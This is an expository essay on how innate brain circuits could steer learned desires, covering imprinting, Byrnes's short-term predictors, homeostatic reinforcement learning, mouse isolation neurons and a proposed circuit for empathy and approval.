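Early learning can also affect desires that appear much later. Keith Kendrick and colleagues (1998) gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. The young animals also had contact with their own species as they grew up. As adults, the males strongly preferred to socialise and mate with females of their foster mother's species, even after three years of living only with their own. The females' preferences were weaker and reversed within a year or two.

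The genome seems to direct a male sheep's desire toward ewes by relying on the fact that whoever nurses a lamb is almost certainly a sheep. It evidently does not give him a complete description of a ewe. Klaus Immelmann had found something similar in male zebra finches, which courted Bengalese finches if Bengalese finches had raised them. Researchers call this sexual imprinting.

Cannell thinks human sexual attraction extends the same mechanism. He proposes that crude detectors for the human form and for features such as symmetry train learned circuits, while other circuits suppress attraction to the people one grew up with. He cites attraction to drawings and abstract human shapes as the kind of mistake one would expect from this mechanism. That is suggestive, but people might respond to a drawing simply because it resembles a person. The sheep and goats are better evidence because the experimenters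 changed who raised them. But the difference between the sexes shows that the same early experience can produce a more lasting preference in some animals than in others.

### A computer model that learned to find hands

Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman (2012) showed that a simple innate cue can guide a machine to a more complex concept. Infants learn early to recognise hands and follow other people's gaze, although both tasks were very difficult for computers at the time. Hands are small in most scenes and constantly change shape, so a system that only looks for frequent patterns in its visual input may never treat them as a category.

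Ullman and colleagues gave their program a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving region of the image reaches a stationary region and makes it move or change, as when a hand picks up a cup. The detector had no description of a hand. But in ordinary videos of people handling objects, the moving region was usually a hand, so the program used these events to collect examples of what hands look like.

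From these examples, the program learned to detect hands by appearance, even when they were not moving anything. It also learned where hands tend to be relative to the rest of the body, and used this to find hands whose shape it didn't recognise. These hands then served as further examples. The mover cue worked better than the alternatives the researchers tried, such as motion in general.

The same events also provided labels for gaze. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the object's position at the moment of contact indicates where they are looking. The program paired this direction with the appearance of the person's head. It could then estimate gaze direction in new images where nobody touched anything.

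This demonstration is stronger than the gosling calculation because the program worked on natural video and had to learn the visual features as well as the weights. In a 2016 paper, Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording cited the model as support for the idea that internally generated signals could steer a learning system towards particular features (quoted in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*). Marblestone has since connected that idea to Byrnes's theory. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specific cost functions, which define what different parts of the cortex learn to do.

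But the model shows only that this kind of learning is possible, not that infants do it. Hands and gaze are also much easier to observe directly than social standing, since a camera can record where someone is looking but not what they think of you.

### Why fear attaches to the spider

When the spider detector responds, the cortex is also representing things other than the spider. The person may be thinking about dinner, standing in a basement and wearing a wool jumper. If the supervisor strengthens every active connection, the predictor will learn to trigger fear in response to all of these things.

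In the earlier text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes answers that innate circuits also influence what a person is thinking about. For example, someone might be daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of their eye. The detector triggers an orienting reflex, which turns their eyes and head towards the spider and forces their attention onto what they see. The daydream stops, and the cortex represents the spider instead. The predictor learns from these new thoughts, so the person doesn't become afraid of Taylor Swift.

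Byrnes adds that the brain can change the predictor's learning rate depending on what the person is paying attention to. In his example, the rate is zero unless they are attending to their visual input, so when they imagine or remember something, the predictor still produces an output but doesn't learn. In the delta rule, attention affects which *x* values are active when a label arrives, and the learning rate determines whether the predictor learns from that label.

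He removed the Taylor Swift example when he revised the essay in May 2026, saying he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly. He still thinks the idea behind it solves a real problem, and that the brain implements it partly through a brief pause in the firing of certain neurons in the striatum. He doesn't know exactly how the brain controls attention and learning rates in these cases, so this part of the theory remains a hypothesis.

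A critic replied that attention is not selective enough. Suppose you are alone in a dark basement and a spider lands on an old exercise bike. You will be looking at both, but you probably won't become afraid of exercise bikes.

Byrnes accepted that you would learn something about the bike. The predictor would treat exercise bikes, that particular bike, the basement and the poor light each as weak evidence of danger. If you saw a different bike in a bright gym, the effect would probably be too small to notice. It would be stronger if you returned to the same bike in the same basement, because the evidence would add up. If spiders jumped out at you from five bikes in five different places, you would probably become nervous around exercise bikes in general. Seeing many harmless bikes would remove the association or allow another system to override it.

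The delta rule behaves in much the same way. Like the grass in the gosling's case, the bike gets some credit at first and loses it when it appears without the spider. Byrnes's reply is therefore reasonable, but it depends on the animal having varied experience. If two things always occur together, neither attention nor further learning will necessarily separate them.

### Has the genome reached an inaccessible concept?

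Cannell believes that proxy matching solves the problem Turner described. Turner replied that Cannell's comment didn't seem to show the genome reliably locating learned concepts. When another reader also argued that innate proxies can point to learned concepts, Turner said he got stuck whenever he tried to imagine a suitable proxy, for instance one for the belief that someone is cheating you. He added that the examples of imprinting rely on things an animal can sense directly, which were always accessible to the genome. For example, a chick can see its mother as a large moving object.

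Turner's answer about imprinting is only partly convincing. Although the mother is visible, it wasn't predictable which neurons would come to represent her individual appearance. If Byrnes is right, an innate circuit became connected to this learned concept without the genome specifying its location. Fear of the word "spider" is an even clearer case, because the sound of the word has nothing in common with the innate cue. The mechanism can therefore solve the addressing problem for some learned concepts.

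But Turner is right that the mechanism works only where a suitable cue exists to supply the label. A snub can be a polite sentence, an invitation that never arrives or a pause before an answer, and no simple sensory detector would respond to all of these.

Cannell suggests that the brain reaches more abstract concepts in stages. For jealousy, it would first use cues to attractiveness to learn whom the person desires. Other detectors would respond to signs of romantic interest, such as smiles, laughter, touch and prolonged eye contact. If those signs passed between the desired person and somebody else, together they could label the concept "the person I want is attracted to another". He also notes that people get angry with inanimate objects, which could mean that a fairly crude cue triggers anger, even though the proper target of anger is a person who has done wrong.

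Cannell offers no evidence that the brain contains the particular circuits he proposes. Each stage can also introduce errors. For example, a smile may be flirtatious or merely polite. Cannell accepts that proxy matching is reliable only when an animal grows up in a sufficiently normal environment. For social standing, Byrnes thinks the missing label can come from the brain's representation of other people's feelings, so the brain would not need a visible cue for every kind of snub.

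### What happens when the concept changes

A predictor that has stopped learning depends on its inputs keeping the same meaning. Suppose a gosling's predictor has a strong connection from a group of neurons that represents its mother. If the cortex later reorganises and those neurons come to represent ponds, the gosling should start following ponds. AI engineers face a similar risk when they train a model to predict rewards and then stop updating it while the rest of the system keeps learning.

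Byrnes doubts that the brain's representations drift this much. Adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, so he infers that the connections between concepts remain fairly stable after early childhood. The inference is reasonable, but old memories might survive because the brain keeps updating the connections as its concepts change, and a frozen predictor would not be updated in this way.

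Learning new facts about something doesn't have to cause a problem either. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope points out that people usually keep their old ways of thinking when they learn new ones. If the old representation of a dog stays active after someone learns about cells, a predictor trained on it will keep responding.

The brain could also continue to supply labels. Each real spider a person sees would then give the predictor a new example, so it can follow gradual changes in the concept. But the detector's mistakes would also continue to affect what the predictor learns. Labels may also become less informative when the predictor triggers the reaction by itself. In defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's own output serves as its supervisory signal, so the error is zero and the predictor learns nothing, whether or not a spider is present. Some other signal, such as a long period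 in which nothing bad happens, has to end this state before the predictor can correct itself.

### Does the cue supply a label or a reward?

So far we have assumed that the innate cue labels a concept, which other circuits then use. A reader of Turner's essay pointed out that in imprinting, the detector might instead connect directly to reward, so that the chick enjoys seeing anything mother-like. The chick would then develop a concept of its mother through reinforcement learning, because recognising her helps it get more of this reward. Pope favours an explanation of this kind, in which simple circuitry attaches positive feelings to certain visual features in the animal's early surroundings.

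On the labelling account, the brain may form the concept through ordinary prediction and the cue only marks it as important, whereas on the reward account the cue helps to determine which concepts the brain forms. In *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, an older essay that he warns may not reflect his current views, Byrnes argued against a direct role for reward in perception. If the brain adjusted its perception to increase reward, a student who enjoyed getting top grades would learn to see top grades on every report card. Predicting sensory input avoids this problem, because a false perception leads to bad predictions.

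One commenter objected that artificial agents have learned to play Atari games from a reward signal alone, developing useful visual features along the way. Byrnes replied that an Atari score comes from outside the agent. An agent that misreads the screen loses the game and can learn from the mistake, but an animal that mistakes a snake pit for somewhere pleasant may not survive to learn from it. Human rewards also depend partly on the cortex's own interpretation of things the brainstem can't interpret, such as a report card.

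Even so, Byrnes accepts that reward can influence concepts indirectly. People pay more attention to things that matter to them, which increases the learning rate in the relevant part of the cortex, so they develop finer distinctions there. He later limited his argument to the early stages of sensory processing, after learning that the inferotemporal cortex, a visual area that helps to recognise objects, receives signals from the brain's reward-learning circuits. A concept such as "mother" could depend on that area or, in a bird, on its equivalent.

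Experiments on chicks suggest that the cue is rewarding. In the 1960s, Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that newly hatched chicks and ducklings learned to step on a pedal to switch on a flashing light. Johnson and Horn later trained chicks to press a pedal for a view of a rotating box. Chicks with damage to the brain region needed for imprinting learned to do this about as well as healthy chicks, but afterwards they showed no preference for the box over an unfamiliar object. The reward of seeing the box was therefore enough to train an action, but not to give the damaged chicks a lasting preference for the box.

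The preferences of Kendrick's male sheep and goats are harder to explain by reward alone. The experience that shaped them came long before the animals were ready to mate, and the preferences lasted through three years without the foster species. A label stored early in life and used later by a different circuit would explain this. But nursing is also rewarding, and a strong enough attachment to the foster mother might have spread to females who looked like her.

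The reader who distinguished the two accounts suspected that both were true. He guessed that reward might train the part of the brain that proposes actions, while labelled concepts help another part judge those actions. A chick could then at first approach its mother because it enjoys seeing large moving things, and later miss her in particular when she is out of sight.

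## Desires defined over the body's own signals

Proxy matching is a proposed way to attach a desire to a concept that has already been learned. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this order is wrong. In comments on Turner's essay, he argued that animals had goals long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex formed its concepts around those goals.

He starts with organisms that have no neurons but still find food, avoid danger and reproduce. Even growing an elephant from a single cell, with every part in the right place, requires circuits that steer towards a complicated goal. The genome could therefore specify such circuits before brains existed. When evolution added a brain that learns by prediction, it didn't have to define food and danger again in terms of sights and sounds, because it could connect the new tissue to the old regulatory systems. These systems' signals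 reach the brain largely through interoception, the sensing of the body's own state, such as hunger, temperature or arousal.

The newer areas learn partly by predicting these signals, so Kulveit thinks their concepts are tied to the old goals from the start. His example is that merely thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates the body's old chemical machinery for fear and fighting. In his view, the brain has learned which situations go with that bodily state and plans to avoid them.

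Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked whether anyone knows that the connection extends to abstract concepts, and said he knew of no evidence that would justify confidence that it does. He also couldn't see how bodily signals would make love of family easier to specify. He didn't consider that the hardest case, though, because some of a person's family is usually close enough to see and hear.

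The example of the armed stranger shows that a learned concept can set off a bodily reaction, which Turner never denied. People could learn to fear weapons from injuries and other people's alarm, and Byrnes's short-term predictors could store what they learned. Kulveit was unsure whether Turner would call his own mechanism direct or indirect. By Turner's definition it is indirect, because the genome specifies the bodily goal and learning supplies the concept of an armed stranger. It is still disputed how many human desires can develop from bodily goals in this way.

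### Goals as expectations that learning cannot revise

Kulveit draws on active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to the theory, the brain has a model of what causes its sensations and works to keep those sensations close to what the model predicts. When sensations and predictions differ, the brain can revise its beliefs or act to make the world fit them.

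Kulveit treats a goal as a fixed prior, an expectation that learning does not revise. A starving animal with the fixed prior "I am not hungry" has a mismatch between that expectation and its body's signals, which lasts until it eats. If the expectation were an ordinary belief, the animal would learn from the evidence to expect hunger, and the mismatch would disappear without a meal. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) calls such fixed expectations "prior preferences" and allows that evolution may have hard-wired some of them.

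*Allostatic Self-efficacy* places the priors for bodily states in hard-wired circuits of the hypothalamus, brainstem and spinal cord. Each prior is a probability distribution. Its mean *μ* is the set point, the value that the body defends, and its variance *σ*² indicates how much deviation the body can tolerate. If the distribution is a bell curve, the surprise at a reading *x* is

surprise = (*x* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*² + a term that does not depend on *x*

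A reading one unit from the set point adds 0.5 to the surprise when *σ* is 1, and 50 when *σ* is 0.1. Blood oxygen has a very narrow prior, and blood pressure a wider one. Set points can also shift temporarily. *Consciousness in active inference* gives the example of an animal fleeing a predator, whose heart rate and blood pressure depart from their usual values while the acidity of its blood hardly changes. So a prior is fixed in the sense that experience does not weaken it, even if its set point shifts with circumstances.

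Learned concepts become important because an animal has no quick way to control most of these variables. It can cool itself by sweating, but no reflex will produce a meal, and food eaten now raises blood sugar only minutes or hours later. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) proposes that the brain learns a model linking events it can control to their later effects on the body. For example, the model connects the sight and taste of a burger, and the movement of grasping it, to the eventual rise in glucose. The animal can then respond to the fact that it isn't eating, which it can correct now, instead of to its low glucose, which it can correct only later. As with Byrnes's predictors, the genome doesn't need to specify where the learned concept is.

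This works for glucose because the signal arrives along a route that the genome can specify. Mathematically, a brain could also have a fixed expectation of being respected, but the genome would have to fix the prior on a variable that the brain has not yet learned to represent, which is Turner's problem again. Active inference can express any goal, but it avoids inaccessibility only for goals whose variables are in a predictable location in the brain.

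### Reward as a return to balance

A second theory keeps the idea of set points but adds an explicit reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's state *H* as a list of quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. They define drive as the distance between the two:

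*D*(*H*) = ᵐ√( |*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + … )

The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive rises as the body moves away from balance. When both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome changes the body's state by *K*, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

If an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water, and both exponents are set to 2, its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5.

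| Outcome | Energy afterwards | Water afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal of 3 units | at set point | 4 short | 4 | 1 |
| Drink of 4 units | 3 short | at set point | 3 | 2 |
| Both | at set point | at set point | 0 | 5 |
| Meal of 9 units | 6 too much | 4 short | 7.2 | −2.2 |

If the animal were hungry but not thirsty, the small meal would reduce its drive from 3 to 0 and so be worth 3. Thirst therefore makes food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need suppresses another in this way; hunger, for instance, inhibits sexual behaviour. They prefer *n* > *m* > 1, so that a given meal is worth more to a hungrier animal even when it has no other need.

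An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward. It will come to value anything that predicts a fall in drive, including money or the sign outside a bakery, wherever the brain represents them. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that learns in this way will look after its body, provided it discounts the future. Let *γ*, a number below 1, be the factor by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward. For any course of behaviour that ends at the set point,

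discounted sum of rewards = starting drive − (1 − *γ*) × discounted sum of later drives

The starting drive is the same whatever the animal does, so the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to balance. Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is equivalent to surprise in Friston's sense. A goal then means the same thing in their theory and in Friston's active inference, although active inference doesn't need a separate reward.

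Even thirst depends on a proxy. In a 1960s experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight into the stomach, although it would have relieved their thirst equally well. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain estimates *K* from taste and other sensations in the mouth, and bases the reward on this estimate. That would also explain why dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food before the animal has digested any of it, and why animals like saccharin, which contains no calories.

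A need of this kind still has a safeguard that a cue detector lacks. Saccharin may taste rewarding, but the animal's energy stays low, so it remains hungry and keeps looking for food. If social desires worked the same way, some signal would have to reveal when company or praise was not real. Keramati and Gutkin do not say what that signal could be. Their theory applies only to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and they name social rewards among those it doesn't yet cover.

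### Neurons that track isolation

*A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) has since described what looks like a system in mice that regulates the need for company. The researchers took adult female mice from cages shared with their sisters, kept them alone for up to five days, and at intervals put each one back with a sister for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent sniffing, grooming and crawling under its sister, though the effect stopped growing after five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days. All six strains of mice showed this rebound, but its strength varied greatly between them, so genes influence how strongly isolation affects a mouse.

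The researchers then used miniature microscopes to watch neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. One group, the "isolation neurons", was active while the mouse was alone, stopped firing soon after a sister arrived and started again when she left. In the strain with the strongest rebound, more isolation neurons were active in mice that sought more contact. A second group, the "reunion neurons", was active only when the mice were together. About 80 per cent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons and can switch them off. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compared the system to a "counter" for an unmet need. Hunger works in a similar way, with one set of hypothalamic neurons sensing food intake and another sensing deprivation.

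To test whether the isolation neurons cause the need for company or only reflect it, Liu and colleagues made them sensitive to light and switched them on in mice that had not been isolated. Mice stimulated before a meeting then sought more contact, and longer stimulation had a larger effect. They also avoided a chamber where the light activated these neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Silencing the neurons in isolated mice reduced the rebound. When the researchers stimulated the reunion neurons instead, isolated mice sought less contact, and mice preferred the chamber where the stimulation took place. Silencing the reunion neurons did not increase the rebound, so other mechanisms may also signal that a mouse has had enough company.

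These results fit a homeostatic theory well, but the unpleasantness of being alone and the urge to seek company seem to depend on partly separate pathways. When the team stimulated only the fibres that run from the isolation neurons to the lateral habenula, a region involved in negative emotions, mice avoided the place where this happened but became no more sociable. A mouse may not have to learn that company brings relief, because the hypothalamus could promote social behaviour more directly.

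### Company or soft touch?

Liu and colleagues found that the mouse hypothalamus relies mainly on touch to detect company. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but couldn't touch them, had as strong a rebound as mice kept entirely alone. Blind mice behaved like sighted ones, and a mutation that impaired pheromone sensing made no difference. But a drug that dulled touch made mice seek contact for longer when they met, as if each minute satisfied them less. Mice without certain touch neurons in the skin showed a weaker rebound.

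The researchers then tested the effect of touch without company, an idea they took from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a cloth dummy rather than a wire one. Mice could run through a bare plastic tunnel or one with a soft lining. After a day alone, mice of the most sensitive strain preferred the soft tunnel. Thirty runs through it reduced how much contact they later sought with a sister, but thirty runs through the bare tunnel did not. In small samples, contact with the soft lining also inhibited more than 90 per cent of 15 isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of 27 reunion neurons.

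So the regulated quantity is probably closer to recent soft touch than to company. The two go together in a nest, so a system that maintains one will usually maintain the other. Unlike saccharin, which leaves the animal hungry, the cloth tunnel seems to satisfy part of the need. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the cloth changes *H* as well as the estimate of *K*.

Touch may not be the only signal involved, though. The neurons responded differently when an isolated mouse met an unfamiliar female, a pup or a castrated male instead of her sister. This could mean the circuit uses learned knowledge of who the other mouse is, or just that the mice touched each other less. A strain that was less sensitive to isolation showed no preference for the soft tunnel, so its need for company may depend less on touch.

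The study also doesn't establish how much of the circuit is innate. Both groups of neurons match cell types in an existing atlas, as one would expect if the genome specifies their wiring. But all the mice had grown up with other mice, and contact in the nest may have helped tune the circuit. *Neural Circuits of Social and Physiological Needs* (2025), a review that Dulac co-wrote, reports increasing evidence that social interaction is a homeostatic need in humans too. If so, touch can't be the only input that satisfies it, since people often feel less lonely after a phone call or a letter. Those effects could come from learned associations with earlier contact, or from signals that mice don't have.

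### What the body does not measure

Kulveit's proposal is most convincing for food, warmth, injury and perhaps simple companionship. For each of these, the body supplies a signal that the genome can connect to reward. Learning can then attach value to any concept that predicts the signal, including recent ones like burgers and abstract ones like money.

It is much less clear which bodily signal would track social standing. A child might learn to value standing for the food and safety it brings, much as Pickett and colleagues suggested for social cues and food. But then we would expect people to care less about standing once they were well fed and safe, which doesn't fit Sutskever's impression that nearly everyone cares about it.

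Insults do affect the body, as Kulveit could point out. They make people blush and their hearts race, and the cortex could learn to predict these changes. But the heart races because the brain has already interpreted the remark as an insult, so sensing the reaction can't explain how the brain first came to react to that remark and not to a harmless one. It might explain why the moment feels so bad, or help the person anticipate the next insult. Soft touch doesn't have this problem, because a mouse's skin can detect it before the mouse knows anything about its sister.

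Even if we ignore how the brain learns, Keramati and Gutkin's formula can't represent a desire for fairness, because the reward depends only on a person's own bodily state before and after an event. Suppose a woman and a man are equally hungry and do the same work, and she receives 3 units of food. The formula gives her the same reward whether he receives 3 units or 9, but she may well resent getting less than he does. To represent her resentment, we would have to add a variable to *H* for how her treatment compares with his.

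The formula allows such a variable, or one for social standing. It might need an unusual set point, since people don't obviously find admiration unpleasant once they have had enough, as they do with food. The larger difficulty is explaining how circuits that the genome can specify would obtain the variable's value. It might come from other people's feelings, if the brain can use its own bodily feelings to represent them. But interoception alone can detect only that the listener's heart is racing, not that Rita thinks he is stupid.

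## How another person's feelings could become a signal

Byrnes thinks the missing information could come from the concepts people have learned for their own feelings. Short-term predictors have already connected these concepts to innate signals for pain, pleasure or fear. If the thought of somebody else's pain activates some of the same concepts, the predictors will send a weak pain signal to the Steering Subsystem. This signal would give innate circuits some information about the other person's feelings through connections that the genome can specify.

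Byrnes's example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* is a punch in the stomach. A predictor has learned to associate the thought "my stomach is getting punched" with cringing. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates a different but overlapping set of neurons, so watching someone else get hit produces a weaker cringe. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second and is involuntary, like thinking of a chair when you see one.

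Ordinary empathy is slower and often takes effort. Byrnes suggests it occurs when a simulation is strong and lasts long enough for the person's own feelings to start matching it. A transient simulation can also lead to unkind reactions, such as enjoying a rival's misery.

### Why overlap is not enough

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that empathy arises from this overlap by default. The brain has to estimate from its learned concepts how rewarding a situation will be. If it represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, it will assign some value to both. Millidge accepts that evolution can strengthen or restrict this basic empathy.

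Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that such empathy would not last. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may expect to like feta, but will form a separate opinion after one bite. Similarly, a baby who enjoys being hugged might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged. But the sight brings none of the sensations that make a hug rewarding, so the brain would soon learn the difference.

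The delta rule from the gosling example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a predictor of your own pleasure has two inputs, "pleasure" and "someone else". It has learned from your own experience to give the first a weight of 1, and the second still has a weight of 0. When you first see that another person is pleased, both inputs are active and the output is 1. But you feel no pleasure yourself, so the label is 0, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the weights change to 0.5 and −0.5. If your own pleasures alternate with other people's, the output for other people's pleasure is 0.25 the second time and 0.14 the fourth, and keeps falling towards 0.

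Concern for others can therefore last only if something stops the brain from correcting the "mistake". Byrnes proposes that the brain switches off the predictor's learning whenever its input concerns someone else.

### An encounter with Zoe

Byrnes describes the full mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first published in November 2024. Suppose your boss, Zoe, walks up to you, smiles and says "hey".

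Innate detectors respond to Zoe's face, voice and way of walking. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes originally called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is another member of the same species). He now calls it the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex. A short-term predictor can also learn to switch on this signal, so the mechanism can work when you are only thinking about Zoe.

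The flag directs your attention to Zoe and, for a moment, away from your own body. While you attend to how you feel, your active feeling-concepts have to match your bodily signals. Once your attention moves away, they can change to whatever best fits your other thoughts, which are now about Zoe. You have learned from your own experience that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile weakly activates your concept of pleasure without your having to imagine being her.

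A predictor then converts this concept into a signal that innate circuits can use. The brain trains the predictor only while you attend to your own body, because that is when the concept of pleasure reliably accompanies the innate pleasure signal. The predictor still responds while you attend to Zoe, but its learning rate is zero, so it doesn't learn that her pleasure fails to produce yours.

The flag also controls a gate, so that when the flag is on and the predictor's output indicates pleasure, the Steering Subsystem treats the pleasure as Zoe's. Two more innate variables then determine the reward. Its sign depends on a variable representing how much she seems like a friend or an enemy, and its size depends on your physiological arousal, a brief rise in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake.

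Byrnes draws the circuit as a series of diagrams. In pseudocode it would look roughly like this:

```
at each moment:
    flag = person detector responds, or learned predictor responds

    if flag is on:
        feeling_concepts = whatever fits your thought of the person
        their_pleasure   = predictor(feeling_concepts)    (no learning)
        reward           = friend × arousal × their_pleasure

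    otherwise, if you are attending to your own body:
        feeling_concepts = whatever fits your bodily signals
        adjust predictor(feeling_concepts) towards your own pleasure
```

*friend* runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, *their_pleasure* from −1 for misery to 1 for delight, and *arousal* from 0 to 1. If *friend* is 0.5 for Zoe, her pleasure is 0.5 and your arousal is 0.8, the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. A neighbour you like just as much, and who is just as pleased, might raise your arousal to only 0.2, giving a reward of 0.05. If you saw Zoe as an enemy, with *friend* at −0.5, the reward for her pleasure would be −0.2. Byrnes adds that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which this formula leaves out.

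The circuit has to keep Zoe's feelings separate from your feelings about her. In one version of Byrnes's example, she is a tyrannical boss whom you find stressful to talk to. A predictor that uses visual concepts learns to raise your arousal when you see her coming. A second predictor, which uses only feeling-concepts, responds to signs that she is stressed, but not to the fact that she stresses you.

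It is less clear how the friend-or-enemy variable gets its value. Byrnes suggests that someone moves towards "friend" when good things happen around them, for instance when they give you food while you are hungry. He imagines two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness, but acknowledges that nobody has found them.

### What the circuit can and cannot detect

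The circuit can respond to what another person seems to feel, because the Steering Subsystem has innate signals for pain and arousal. It can't respond directly to what they see or think. For example, if you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use this because it has no innate signal for saxophones.

This poses a difficulty in the case of Rita, who implied that the listener was stupid. If she was irritated when she said it, the circuit can detect her displeasure, and the remark will hurt. But if she was enjoying herself and the listener regards her as a friend, her enjoyment should feel good to him. Byrnes could answer that the insult briefly makes her an enemy, so her enjoyment feels unpleasant. He does think that people can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two. But the brain would first have to recognise the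 remark as hostile, and how it recognises an insult was the original problem. Past experience of what follows such remarks might be enough, though Byrnes hasn't worked out how the variable is updated.

He calls his confidence in the innate detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", and he feels "pretty good" about the shift of attention and the way the brain reads out other people's feelings. He describes the circuits for particular social instincts as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". Experiments such as those on zebrafish support the detectors, and experiments on fear support learned predictors. The rest of the theory depends on a flag for other people switching off learning about one's own feelings, which no experiment has yet shown.

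### How compassion could become a wish for approval

The circuit described so far makes you want your friends to be happy. Byrnes argues that the same circuit can explain why people want to be liked, because it is most active when Zoe is already thinking about you. On his account, it doesn't need another part to detect whether her pleasure has anything to do with you.

Byrnes's main example is eye contact, and he proposes that the brainstem has an innate detector for it. Someone who meets your eyes is almost certainly thinking about you, while someone whose voice you overhear may not know you exist. People who turn to face you or say "hey" are often thinking about you too. Byrnes suggests that detectors for being noticed have a long evolutionary history, since a mouse that a fox has just spotted should stop hiding and run.

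Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2002) found that babies two to five days old looked longer at a face whose eyes were directed at them than at one looking away. This fits an innate detector of eye contact, but it doesn't show that eye contact makes babies respond more strongly to how the other person feels.

The wish for approval then develops through ordinary reinforcement learning. In Byrnes's theory, a desire forms when a learned concept is active just before a reward, and the desire lasts only if the concept keeps predicting reward. If Zoe's pleasure is most rewarding when she is paying attention to you, the concept that best predicts the reward is something like "Zoe is pleased with me".

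However, the circuit doesn't detect exactly that concept. If Zoe looks you in the eye while happily describing her holiday, the circuit should reward you just as it would if she were admiring your work. We might therefore expect people to want others to be happy in their company, whatever the reason. Byrnes partly accepts this in a later essay, *Social drives 2* (2025), where he now treats the drive to feel liked or admired as one effect of a broader reward rather than a separate innate drive. For example, he thinks giving Zoe good news feels good because she will be happy to hear it, and not only because she will like you more afterwards. Being liked would still become desirable, because people who like you are usually pleased to see you.

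The two motives can also differ in strength, although they come from the same circuit. Byrnes imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts when she hears people talking in the distance but reacts strongly when somebody looks at her. Most of her rewards would come when others are thinking about her, so she would learn to want approval more than she learns to care about people in general. He suggests many autistic people have the reverse pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. These are conjectures, and he didn't check whether people with low arousal care more about status relative to compassion, as his theory predicts.

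The role of arousal would explain why people want admiration from some people more than others. Byrnes now thinks this desire depends on how important an interaction with the person feels, though he used to think we crave admiration from those we admire. His nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but barely cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him. But a child also has practical reasons to care what his parents think, so this example doesn't show that the desire comes from an innate circuit.

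### Four kinds of reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, according to whether you see the other person as a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to feel good about you |
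| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

He thinks these rewards can come from thought alone. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel pleased now, even though the speaker has gone. If the system responded only to current sensory input, you would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem of a nearby spider. The flag and the friend-or-enemy variable therefore have their own learned predictors. This could explain Marblestone's shame at the thought of LeCun hearing him explain a theory badly. Marblestone can imagine LeCun's displeasure even if LeCun is absent and has never heard the podcast.

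If sympathy reward makes you feel bad when a friend suffers, you can help the friend, but you can also look away. Byrnes lists other ways to avoid the feeling, such as seeing the person as an enemy, as unimportant, or as not really a person. The theory therefore explains indifference easily, but it is harder to explain why people so often keep paying attention to those who suffer. Byrnes attributes this partly to approval reward, since people like to imagine that others will admire their compassion. He also thinks worry can hold a person's attention on a problem they would prefer to ignore.

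Byrnes uses approval reward to explain even more, including the wish to take credit and avoid blame, and much of people's concern with norms. For instance, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds more than they copy 40-year-olds, because the older teenagers' approval matters more to them. He also thinks people get a small reward from imagining how they look to others, and that this is what we call pride. He guesses that it happens about 10,000 times a day. He noticed the habit in himself when a compliment on one of his essays made him want to reread it, apparently so that he could imagine the admirer reading each paragraph.

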